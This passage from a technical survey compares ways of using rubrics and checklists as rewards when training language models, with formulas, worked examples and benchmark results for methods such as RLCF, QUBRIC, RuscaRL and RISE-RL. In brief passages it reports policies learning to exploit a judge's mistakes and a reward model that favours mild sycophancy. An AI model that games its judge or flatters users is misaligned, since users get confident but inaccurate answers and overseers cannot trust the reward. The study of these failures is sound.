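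The full method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), uses 130,000 prompts from WildChat. Each criterion on a prompt's checklist has a weight from 0 to 100. A judge marks the response on each criterion 25 times, also from 0 to 100, and the method averages the marks to reduce noise. If a program can check the criterion exactly, the method averages the program's result with the judge's. The response's score is the weighted average over the checklist.

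Before training, RLCF samples two responses to each prompt from the starting policy and keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. In each pair, the response with the higher checklist score becomes the chosen one, whereas in classic RLHF an annotator made that choice. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, so despite its name, RLCF doesn't score new rollouts as the policy changes.

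In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one general criterion to every checklist of specific ones and gave it the maximum weight. It requires the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write rubrics for 13,000 prompts. Of these, 5,000 came from a collection of instructions, 5,000 came from a collection of writing tasks, and 3,000 were synthetic requests for help with decisions. A small model first labels the type of task, and GPT-5 then writes criteria suited to that type, which are meant to separate one acceptable response from another. Another model separately picks out requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and writes the tests. The method discards any test that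 still won't run after three rewrites.

The reward combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (rubric score + code score + α × holistic score) / (2 + α)

For the rubric score, a judge marks each criterion "yes" (1), "part" (0.5) or "no" (0), and the method takes the weighted average. The code score is the share of tests the response passes. The holistic score is a mark out of 10 for the whole response, divided by 10. If the prompt has no testable requirement, the formula becomes (rubric score + α × holistic score) / (1 + α).

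The weight α starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 800 steps, which is about the length of a training run. Weng and colleagues expect the holistic score to be most useful early on, when responses to the same prompt differ greatly in overall quality. They didn't test other schedules.

### One vague prompt, from criteria to score

This example uses the InstructGPT prompt that asked for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The criteria, responses and marks are invented, but the calculation follows Weng and colleagues' formula. Response A gives five general tips. Response B gives four detailed ideas, and response C gives the same four and a fifth.

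| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers different causes, such as boredom, exhaustion and low pay | 4 | part | yes | yes |
| Gives a first step for each idea | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Invites the person to say what has changed | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Suggests how to tell whether an idea is working | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Rubric score | | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Code score (exactly five ideas) | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
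| Holistic score | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward at the start of training (α = 1) | | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Reward at the end (α = 0) | | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Response C wins comfortably, but A beats B even though A's rubric score is only a third of B's, because a single test that counts ideas has as much influence as the entire rubric. If the person had asked for "some ideas" instead of five, there would be no test, and at the start of training B would beat A by 0.85 to 0.50. Penalizing B is defensible because the person did ask for five, but many people would probably prefer B's four ideas to A's five.

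Weng and colleagues then subtract the group's mean reward from each response's reward and multiply the result by six. At the start of training, this gives advantages of 1.13 for C, −0.27 for A and −0.87 for B. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Weng and colleagues skip that step, so responses with nearly equal rewards get small advantages. For example, a group of two responses with rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 would get advantages of −0.03 and 0.03.

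The criteria are still guesses about what the person wants. Someone who has already decided to resign would need different ones, and another model might have given more weight to encouragement. Shan and Shao describe rubrics of this kind as point estimates, because the method picks one of the many rubrics that could fit the prompt and doesn't record how uncertain the choice was.

### Do the criteria help, or only the judge?

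Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.4 to 60.1 after training with the three-part reward. Its creative writing score rose from 59.4 to 79.8, which accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Three other models' average scores rose by 4.7 to 8.0 points. But these figures compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics.

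Weng and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changing only the reward. IFEval and IFBench test whether responses follow explicit constraints, and WritingBench tests writing quality.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
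| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and holistic score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, holistic score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The rubric's lead over the reward model comes almost entirely from IFEval. On WritingBench, the reward model did slightly better, even though it had no written criteria for good writing. The reward model was also much smaller than the judge that applied the rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria.

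A fairer test uses the same judge without a rubric. With only a holistic score as the reward, the policy reached 64.6 on IFEval, about the same as with the rubric, but 53.2 on WritingBench, 4.7 points lower. The rubric therefore helped this judge most with writing, where it's hardest to tell from the prompt what to look for. However, GPT-4.1 graded WritingBench, and its criteria for a good response may overlap with GPT-5's.

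Viswanathan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for checklists. They trained one policy on checklist scores and another on holistic scores from the same judge. The checklist policy met every FollowBench constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.3% for the other policy, and scored 84.1% on InFoBench, compared with 76.1%. Some of the advantage came from the programs, since training on checklists without them reached 73.8% on FollowBench.

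Scalar reward models produced mixed results. The policy trained with Skywork had a higher win rate than RLCF's on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8% against 36.2%), but it followed constraints on FollowBench less well than before training. RLCF was the only method to improve the model on all five benchmarks. All these policies started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. When the researchers started from the base model instead, RLCF did worse on FollowBench than supervised fine-tuning (51.7% against 55.8%).

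The checklists picked the better response on RewardBench less often than the reward models did, especially for safety, where the checklists scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%. One reward can therefore rank responses less accurately than another and still train a better policy.

Rubrics seem to help weaker judges rank responses more than they help stronger ones, perhaps because a strong judge can already pick out the relevant criteria. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, Weng and colleagues' weaker judge scored 66.3 with holistic marks and 72.2 with rubrics, while their stronger judge scored 80.0 with holistic marks and 77.0 with rubrics. Both judges scored highest with a combination of the two methods. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size they tested to identify the better medical answer, and helped the smallest ones most.

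### Adding a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric's author a reference answer as well as the prompt. They built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. A model labelled each criterion "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". For weighted sums, which the researchers call explicit aggregation, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

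Implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark, produced the best results overall. Compared with a judge that gave a mark out of 10 without a rubric (the "Direct-Likert" baseline), it improved the policy's results, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics, so it may favour policies trained with rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing evidence that the policies learned something general, because its questions have exact answers.

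In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with and without reference answers, which helps separate the value of the reference from the value of the rubric. The table gives the policies' scores on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One mark, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One mark, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

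A rubric or a reference answer alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve, so their contributions must partly overlap. In the bottom right cell, only the rubric's writer sees the reference, so the judge gets that information indirectly, through the rubric.

A criterion can also turn a detail of the reference answer into a requirement. One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that amount an essential criterion. A response that recommended a different dose would fail that criterion, whatever its reasoning.

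A short reference answer contributes much less to the rubric. In one science example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question and the rubric-writing model's own knowledge. One criterion requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" work. The model copied this word from the question, where it is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

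How the criteria were weighted mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged, but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too generic to help, because predicting a model's most serious mistakes takes human expertise.

### Asking experts

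Mehta and colleagues employed experts because they think language models tend to miss what a user really wants. Their example is someone who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A literal reading of the request might lead to criteria that reward beginners' vocabulary lists. Before writing criteria, the experts therefore read responses from several models and describe in their own words what the user wants and why.

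Their training set, part of a collection called ComplexConstraints, has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. The experts also wrote the prompts, which were mostly about professional writing and planning, so no one had to guess what an unknown user meant. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

Rubric writers usually aim for criteria that each test one thing. Mehta and colleagues argue that applying this literally makes the reward worse, and they aim for the smallest unit that still means something. Suppose the headache rubric includes the criterion "says that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care". A rubric writer could split it into "mentions sudden, severe headaches" and "mentions emergency care". The dangerous response "Don't bother with emergency care for a sudden, severe headache" would fail the original criterion but earn full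 marks on the two new ones.

Specification writers also test every criterion on the judge. The writer marks a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion asked a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as alliteration. The writer fixed this by specifying that alliteration meant repeating stressed consonants at the start of words. Such ambiguity matters more in training than in an ordinary test, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

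After training on about 900 of the prompts, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria for prompts it hadn't seen, up from 57.9%. A model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9%. The 4B model's score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%, although every training prompt was a single message. These figures come from one training run, and we don't know whether the experts were worth the expense, because the experiment didn't include a policy trained on the same prompts with model-written rubrics or holistic scores.

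Studies conflict on whether human-written rubrics work better than model-written ones. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found a gap of about 27 points in accuracy between the two when the same judge applied them. But in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment on HealthBench, the policy trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers. The two studies measured different things, and the reference answers may have supplied much of the expertise that the models lacked. Model-written rubrics scored 32.0% without reference answers, which is some support for using experts.

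### Recovering the criteria behind existing preferences

A company with a reward model already has a standard, but nobody can read it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, an OpenAI method that trains a language model to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices. The model writes candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. The best rubric is the one that minimises the average of:

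KL(reward model's P(A preferred to B), judge's P(A preferred to B, given the rubric))

Suppose the reward model gives response A an 88% chance of being preferred. The divergence is zero if the judge also gives it 88%, 0.33 if the judge gives it 50%, and 1.51 if the judge gives it 12%. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric writer more likely to produce rubrics with a low average divergence, and its next prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts.

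Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. The first was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The rubric recovered from it rewarded concrete results such as code or lists, even when they contained minor inaccuracies. It also rewarded accepting the user's premise and answering confidently, which the researchers call mild sycophancy. The second was trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its rubric put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly. In another test, a reward model for web pages gave a higher score to a page with broken buttons because it looked better.

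A recovered rubric therefore inherits the faults of the preferences behind it, and a developer who used it unedited would reward those faults. But the developer can see the line about minor inaccuracies and delete it. Sodhi and colleagues didn't train a policy on the rubrics, so it is unknown whether such an edit would improve one. They also acknowledge that removing a criterion may not cleanly remove the preference behind it.

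The rubric also misses part of the standard. For the ordinary users, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics learned directly from the users' choices reached only about 64%, probably because the reward model had smoothed out some of the noise in those choices.

ARGO also produces one rubric for a whole domain, so it would leave out criteria specific to the headache question, such as asking about painkillers. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that future work combine the general rubric with criteria for each prompt.

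### What the criteria cost

| Source of the criteria | Who writes them | What developers need first | Scale | Comparison for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Language model | A capable model | 130,000 prompts (RLCF); 13,000 (Weng and colleagues) | Same judge without a rubric |
| A reference answer | Language model | A good answer to every prompt | About 40,000 prompts | Same judge without a rubric, with and without references |
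| Expertise | Specialists | Specialists and reviewers | 1,000 prompts | Same policy before training |
| Existing preferences | Language model trained for the task | A reward model and pairs of responses | One rubric per domain | None |

When a language model writes the rubrics, grading responses takes far more work than writing the rubrics. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, the judge graded 512 responses per step, criterion by criterion, or about 410,000 over a run of 800 steps. GPT-5 wrote only 13,000 rubrics. Training Qwen3-4B took about 768 GPU-hours, not counting the 16 other GPUs that ran the judge. To save time, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning for criteria with low weights.

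RLCF's judge took 92 hours on eight GPUs to grade the responses, while training the policy took about three hours. Reducing the number of scores per criterion from 25 to five cut the grading time to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good, but the improvement on FollowBench's harder constraints became less consistent.

A cheaper model can also write the rubrics. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model, the three-part reward's score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 85.1 to 84.5, though they didn't train a policy with the new rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with rubrics that different models wrote without reference answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2% on HealthBench, and the one trained with a seven-billion-parameter model's rubrics scored 31.9%.

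Mehta and colleagues don't report what their experts cost. At the median of 19 criteria per prompt, 1,000 prompts would have roughly 19,000. If we assume that writing, testing and reviewing each one takes five minutes, the work would take almost 1,600 hours, not counting the time needed to write the prompts.

### When the prompt is too vague for good criteria

Even an expert may struggle to write a useful rubric for a very broad request. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "explain machine learning", which has so many good answers that no list of criteria could cover them. The rubric's writer has to settle for a criterion like "explains the subject clearly", which leaves the judge to decide what "clearly" means.

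One approach is to prefer criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them. A judge can easily check whether a response "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding", but has to know the science to check whether it gives a "scientifically accurate" explanation. Judges from different model families agreed more often on the first kind of criterion, although the comparison included only 59 of the second kind.

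Making the prompt more specific can backfire. One user asked, in broken English, what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite changed this to a question about the upper limit of the normal range in a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline, and its rubric required the exact figure and the source. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

QUBRIC rewrites the prompt and the rubric together. Several strong models answer the original question, and the method extracts the key points from their answers. It then builds a realistic situation in which one or two of these points are the correct answer. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor has a patient who is an Olympic powerlifter with a level of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's response with the policy's and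 looking for what the policy left out. One of the 13 criteria in the new rubric was whether the response ruled out natural causes, and 10 of the 13 separated good responses from bad ones.

A final filter keeps only prompts on which the policy passes between 20% and 50% of the time, since it learns little from prompts that are much easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues used the remaining 8,000 prompts to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The table shows the model's results on the two parts of ArenaHard.

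| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Prompts reworded but not narrowed | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Realistic situations without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| QUBRIC without the final filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training with rubrics for the original prompts made the model slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. QUBRIC improved the model by 5.5 points on hard prompts and 7.3 on creative writing. Without QUBRIC's filter, however, the model scored only about a point higher on hard prompts than the one trained on the original prompts, so rewriting the prompts alone doesn't explain the gain.

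A vague prompt makes it harder to write a good rubric, but the rubric can still help. On MultiChallenge, the policy trained on the original prompts scored 44.5, up from 40.2 before training and the same as QUBRIC. Its average on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 58.1, while QUBRIC's was 62.7. Each of these results comes from a single run. RLCF also improved a smaller model on Arena-Hard by training on users' own prompts.

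Rewriting also changes what the policy practises. The man who asked about testosterone may only have wanted the normal range and advice on getting a blood test, but the powerlifter's case teaches the policy to investigate an abnormal result. A rewritten prompt also supplies facts that a real user would probably leave out. If a rewritten headache prompt included how often the person took painkillers, the policy would have no reason to ask, so training couldn't reinforce asking.

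## What happens when the policy is shown the rubric during training?

A policy that can read the rubric usually follows it. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on medical and scientific questions, with and without the rubric in the prompt. On the medical questions, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 33% without the rubric and 78% with it. Across all four models and both subjects, the rubric raised scores by 31 to 46 points before any training.

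A training method has to make that improvement last after the rubric is removed. Researchers have tried gradually reducing the help, limiting it to criteria the policy keeps missing, giving it only when a diagnosis shows it is needed, and showing the rubric to a second copy of the model instead.

### Help that fades during training

Zhou and colleagues presented Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning (RuscaRL) at ICML in 2026. The idea of scaffolding comes from educational psychology, where it means structured help that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves.

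A formula sets how much of the rubric each of the eight rollouts for a prompt sees. For rollout i:

criteria shown = round(criteria in the rubric × step factor × (8 − i) / 7)

The step factor starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 during training. With ten criteria and a step factor of 0.8, the group looks like this:

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
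| Before rounding | 8.0 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Criteria shown | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

RuscaRL picks criteria at random and lists them in the prompt as points to include or avoid. The prompt also tells the policy not to mention them, so that the response reads as if it were written without them. The judge scores every rollout on all ten criteria, including the one whose prompt listed none.

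The earlier interview rates were 30% with the criterion about painkillers and 1% without it. At those rates, if the level of help is drawn at random for each rollout separately, using the shares in the table, the chance of at least one interview in the group is 67%. That is closer to the 94% for full help than to the 7.7% for none.

The step factor follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

step factor = 1 / (1 + exp(125 × (t − 0.2)))

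Here t is the fraction of training completed. The factor falls from 0.998 at 15% of training to 0.5 at 20% and 0.002 at 25%, so the rubric's help ends quite suddenly. On medical data, Zhou and colleagues trained for five passes over 4,500 prompts, which means the policy had the rubric's help for about one pass and trained without it for the other four.

### How much does the scaffolding add?

Zhou and colleagues tested the policies with no rubric in the prompt. They used HealthBench-500, a random set of 500 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

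| Starting model | Before training | Rubric used only for grading | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

For the first model, grading with the rubric accounted for 28.6 of the 33 points gained, and scaffolding for the other 4.4. Scaffolding contributed about 40% of the gain for the second model and more than half for the third. The third model also scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3, which scored 59.8, but it had been trained on 4,500 conversations from the same benchmark. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, RuscaRL raised the third model's score only from 84.2 to 84.8.

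The benefit shrank when the policy had already learned from good answers. Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate answers that GPT-4.1 had written with the rubric's help. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 56.9 with scaffolding and 55.5 without. For the base version of the same model, scaffolding made the result slightly worse (35.4 against 36.5). Zhou and colleagues suspect that imitation and scaffolding help in much the same way, by exposing the policy to answers it wouldn't have found alone.

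Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 36.8 when every rollout saw the whole rubric throughout training, about 15 points lower than when no rollout saw it. A policy that always has the rubric may learn to rely on it. In separate tests, showing different shares of the rubric to the eight rollouts in a group worked better than showing all of them the full rubric or none of it, and withdrawing the rubric on a sigmoid schedule worked better than withdrawing it more slowly. Showing the rubric still helped when it was incomplete. After Zhou and colleagues deleted half the criteria at random, RuscaRL scored 48.1, compared with 43.2 when the rubric was used only for grading.

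### Learning from answers the policy wouldn't have written

With scaffolding, the policy writes its responses with criteria in the prompt, but training is supposed to improve how it responds when it sees only the question. The responses are therefore off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the one being trained.

The usual remedy is to weight each response by its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With the same interview rates, each interview gets a weight of 1/30 and each list gets 0.99/0.70, or 1.41. This cancels the increase that the criterion produced, so interviews again make up 1% of the total weight. Interviews still appear in more groups, but each one has very little influence.

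GRPO already uses a ratio like this for every token to compare the current policy with the slightly older version that generated the rollouts. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Current policy's probability | Older policy's probability | HealthBench-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rubric | Without the rubric | 56.4 |
| Without the rubric | With the rubric | 44.8 |
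| With the rubric | With the rubric | 45.7 |

Zhou and colleagues consider the middle row the theoretically correct choice and attribute its lower score to noisy updates. Token-by-token ratios only approximate the correction for a whole response. Both alternatives scored well below the 52.0 the model reached without scaffolding, so RuscaRL's advantage depends on leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

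RuscaRL uses the top row. It treats an interview written with the rubric's help as if the policy had written it unaided. If the interview scores well, the update makes the policy more likely to write it when given only the question. This is close to having the policy imitate the best of its own assisted answers. It helps the policy keep the behaviour without the rubric, but the usual mathematical argument that each update should raise the unaided policy's average reward no longer applies.

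Hou and colleagues point out that mixing assisted and unaided responses also changes the advantages GRPO gives the unaided ones. Suppose four unaided responses get rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. On their own, the better two have advantages of +1. If the group also contains four assisted responses with rewards of 0.8, the mean rises to 0.6 and the better two have advantages of −0.47. Training then makes the policy's best unaided responses less likely because they scored lower than responses written with help.

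### Two less successful reproductions

Hou and colleagues trained policies with RuscaRL's published settings on RubricHub, a collection of prompts with rubrics. In the two runs whose progress they plotted, the reward collapsed when the policy was no longer shown the rubric, about 100 steps into a 500-step run, and never regained its earlier level. Qwen3-14B averaged 57.1 across eight benchmarks before training, 58.9 after RuscaRL, and 67.2 after training with the rubric used only for grading. On a creative-writing test, RuscaRL lowered the model's score from 64.9 to 42.8.

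*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared RuscaRL with grading alone on four science benchmarks. RuscaRL scored 0.1 to 3.3 points lower on each.

Both teams were presenting competing methods, and Hou and colleagues' comparison wasn't fully matched. For example, their RuscaRL runs had a KL penalty, but their runs with grading alone didn't. They also gave the policy less help per prompt than the original experiment did. With 64 prompts per step, the first 100 steps cover 6,400 of the 17,444 writing prompts, so most never came with any criteria. On HealthBench, each prompt had come with criteria about once. This difference could have made the switch harder for the policy, though Hou and colleagues didn't test this. Even so, scaffolding seems much less reliable than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest.

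### Showing only what the policy keeps missing

Hou and colleagues' own method, RISE-RL, keeps assisted and unaided responses apart. The policy first writes eight responses to the bare question, and the judge marks them on every criterion. Each criterion then gets a priority:

priority = weight × number of responses that missed it

| Headache criterion | Weight | Missed by | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
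| Asks how often the person takes painkillers | 2 | 8 of 8 | 16 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | 3 of 8 | 12 |
| Suggests a headache diary | 1 | 7 of 8 | 7 |
| Advises an appointment | 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 |

These failure counts are invented. The question about painkillers comes first even though the warning signs have twice its weight. RISE-RL adds up to five of the highest-priority criteria to the end of the user's message, in a sentence such as "please pay attention to the following aspects". The policy then writes eight more responses. The judge scores these on the whole rubric, because a response can meet the added criteria and get worse on others. RISE-RL keeps only the responses that score above the average of those written without the added criteria.

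GRPO learns from the unaided responses as usual. A separate loss teaches the policy to reproduce the retained ones from the bare question. It pushes on each token with a strength, relative to ordinary imitation, of:

0.1 / (p + 0.1)

Here p is the probability that the policy gives the token without help. A token with a probability of 1% gets 91% of the ordinary update, while a token at 90% gets only 10%. If the words that open an interview are the unlikely part, training concentrates on them. This fits *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, which found that starting on an alternative solution was the main difficulty.

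RISE-RL stops giving help once assisted responses no longer gain much over unaided ones. For Qwen3-14B on medical prompts, Hou and colleagues tried several stopping points:

| Help ends after | HealthBench | Average of three medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| No help given | 57.9 | 70.9 |
| 20 steps | 58.5 | 72.0 |
| 40 steps | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| 60 steps | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| 100 steps | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| Help never ends | 56.0 | 71.1 |

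Showing the policy the rubric throughout training again hurts performance, at least on HealthBench, but exactly when to stop showing it matters little. Stopping automatically once the training reward had risen by 0.1 worked about as well as stopping at a hand-picked step for writing, and slightly better for science.

Across eight benchmarks, RISE-RL beat grading alone by an average of 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Grading alone had raised the two models by 9 and 10 points. Part of RISE-RL's additional gain comes from using more computation. On writing, it led by 2.3 points with the smaller model, but the lead fell to 1.2 when Hou and colleagues gave grading alone roughly the same training time.

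The choice of criteria to show the policy seems to matter too. On two science tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 when trained with the criteria RISE-RL prioritizes, 60.5 with the five most heavily weighted criteria and 59.5 with five random ones. Using the rubric only for grading gave 61.1, so showing poorly chosen criteria may be worse than showing none. But most of the difference comes from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, and repeated evaluations of the same policy on it typically differ by a point or more.

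### Giving help according to a diagnosis

Huang, Zhang and colleagues' method, Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL), looks for weaknesses that recur across prompts. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for 2,460 science questions into groups and links the groups to six general capabilities, such as explaining causes, designing experiments and assessing evidence.

Before each update, the policy writes four responses to a question without help. RSRL combines their scores for each capability with the policy's record on other questions, then selects the capability that falls furthest below a fixed threshold. It gives help only if the shortfall is large enough and either every response got the lowest score or very few got any credit. In that case, the policy writes four responses with help and four without. Otherwise, it writes all eight without help. Help can therefore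 stop for one capability while continuing for another, and it can resume if the policy's performance drops.

RSRL compares the policy's probability for each token under three prompts: the question alone, the question with the relevant criteria, and the question with neutral, general instructions. It then raises the probability of tokens that the criteria make more likely than the general instructions do. This separates the effect of the criteria from that of a longer prompt.

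RSRL also corrects for the mismatch that RuscaRL ignores. Half the responses come from the unaided distribution P and half from the assisted distribution Q, so each response gets the weight:

P / (0.5 × P + 0.5 × Q)

No weight can exceed 2, which keeps the updates stable. But with the earlier figures of 1% and 30%, each interview gets a weight of 0.065, so the correction again reduces interviews from 15.5% of the responses to 1% of the total weight.

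The final policy, trained from Qwen3-4B, outscored one trained with grading alone by 2.6 points on the science benchmark ResearchQA, 1.8 on SQAv2, 2.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.1 on held-out questions from RubricHub. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about five questions.

The help may not have caused much of this. In a separate check on 900 questions, Huang and colleagues measured the help's effect on the targeted capability's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average gain was 0.002 at the basic strength and 0.013 at four times that strength, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The weights were also nearly equal at the basic strength, so assisted and unaided responses came from almost the same distribution.

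An ablation seems to point the other way. On 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.4 and the version without help scored 48.4. But grading alone, a simpler method that also gives no help, scored 54.3 on the same questions. Either the rest of RSRL harms a policy trained without the help, or results vary considerably between runs.

### Letting a teacher read the rubric

Rezaei and colleagues use the rubric to train a model without having a judge grade anything. They make two copies of the starting model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question, and its parameters are updated during training. The teacher also sees the rubric, and its parameters stay fixed.

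The student writes one response. At every token, the teacher reads the question, the rubric and what the student has written so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

½ × KL(student, average) + ½ × KL(teacher, average)

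Suppose that at the start of a reply about the headache, the student assigns a 1% probability to opening with a question, and the teacher assigns 30%. If we treat every other opening as one alternative, the divergence is 0.098. It would be zero if the two agreed. Rezaei and colleagues also clip the divergence so that extreme differences don't dominate.

This method has an advantage over GRPO when none of the rollouts contains an interview. The teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, so the student can become more likely to open with a question even when its response opened with a list. Later in that response, though, the teacher's probabilities can only train the student on how to continue the list.

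Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, for which GPT-4o mini graded 16 rollouts per prompt. The two methods produced almost identical average gains over the starting models. On medical questions, the gains were 6.1 points for self-distillation and 5.9 for GRPO, and on science they were 4.9 and 4.5. Most of these results come from a single run, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences below one point as ties. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better than self-distillation in some settings.

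Training gave the students only a small part of the improvement they got from having the rubric in the prompt. On medical questions, the seven-billion-parameter model gained 11.9 points from training, compared with 45 from seeing the rubric. That is about a quarter, and the share was between 8% and 18% for the other combinations of model and subject. These shares are rough because the starting scores differ somewhat between the two measurements. GRPO's gains were similar, so the limit isn't specific to self-distillation. Much of a rubric probably can't be guessed from the question. A student can learn that advice about headaches should include warning signs, but not that one particular rubric requires a certain dose of a certain drug.

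### Gains and costs

| Method | Who sees the criteria | When the help ends | Gain over grading alone | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuscaRL | Up to seven of eight rollouts | About a fifth of the way through | 4.4 to 7.8 points on HealthBench-500; losses in both reproductions | Longer prompts |
| RISE-RL | Eight additional rollouts | When it stops paying off | 1.3 and 3.3 points on average | 24% more training time in one writing run |
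| RSRL | Four of eight rollouts, if needed | When the diagnosis improves | 0.1 to 2.6 points | Four diagnostic responses per question |
| Self-distillation | A frozen teacher | The student never has it | 0.2 and 0.4 points on average | A teacher pass over each response, but no judge |

The gains in the table come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Judge calls are easier to compare. Self-distillation needed none, while GRPO, with 16 rollouts and five passes over the data, needed 80 per prompt, or about a million for the medical set and 1.6 million for the science set. On the seven-billion-parameter model, self-distillation's best responses were also about half as long as GRPO's.

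In RuscaRL, grading took 60 of the 115 seconds in each step. A lighter judge cut this to 18 seconds, but the final score fell from 56.4 to 48.9. This was lower than the score with the original judge when the rubric was used only for grading and not shown to the policy. In this case, the quality of the judge mattered more than whether the policy had seen the rubric.

### New strategies or higher scores?

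None of the four studies counted distinct strategies in the trained policies' answers. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing for them, using three kinds of evidence.

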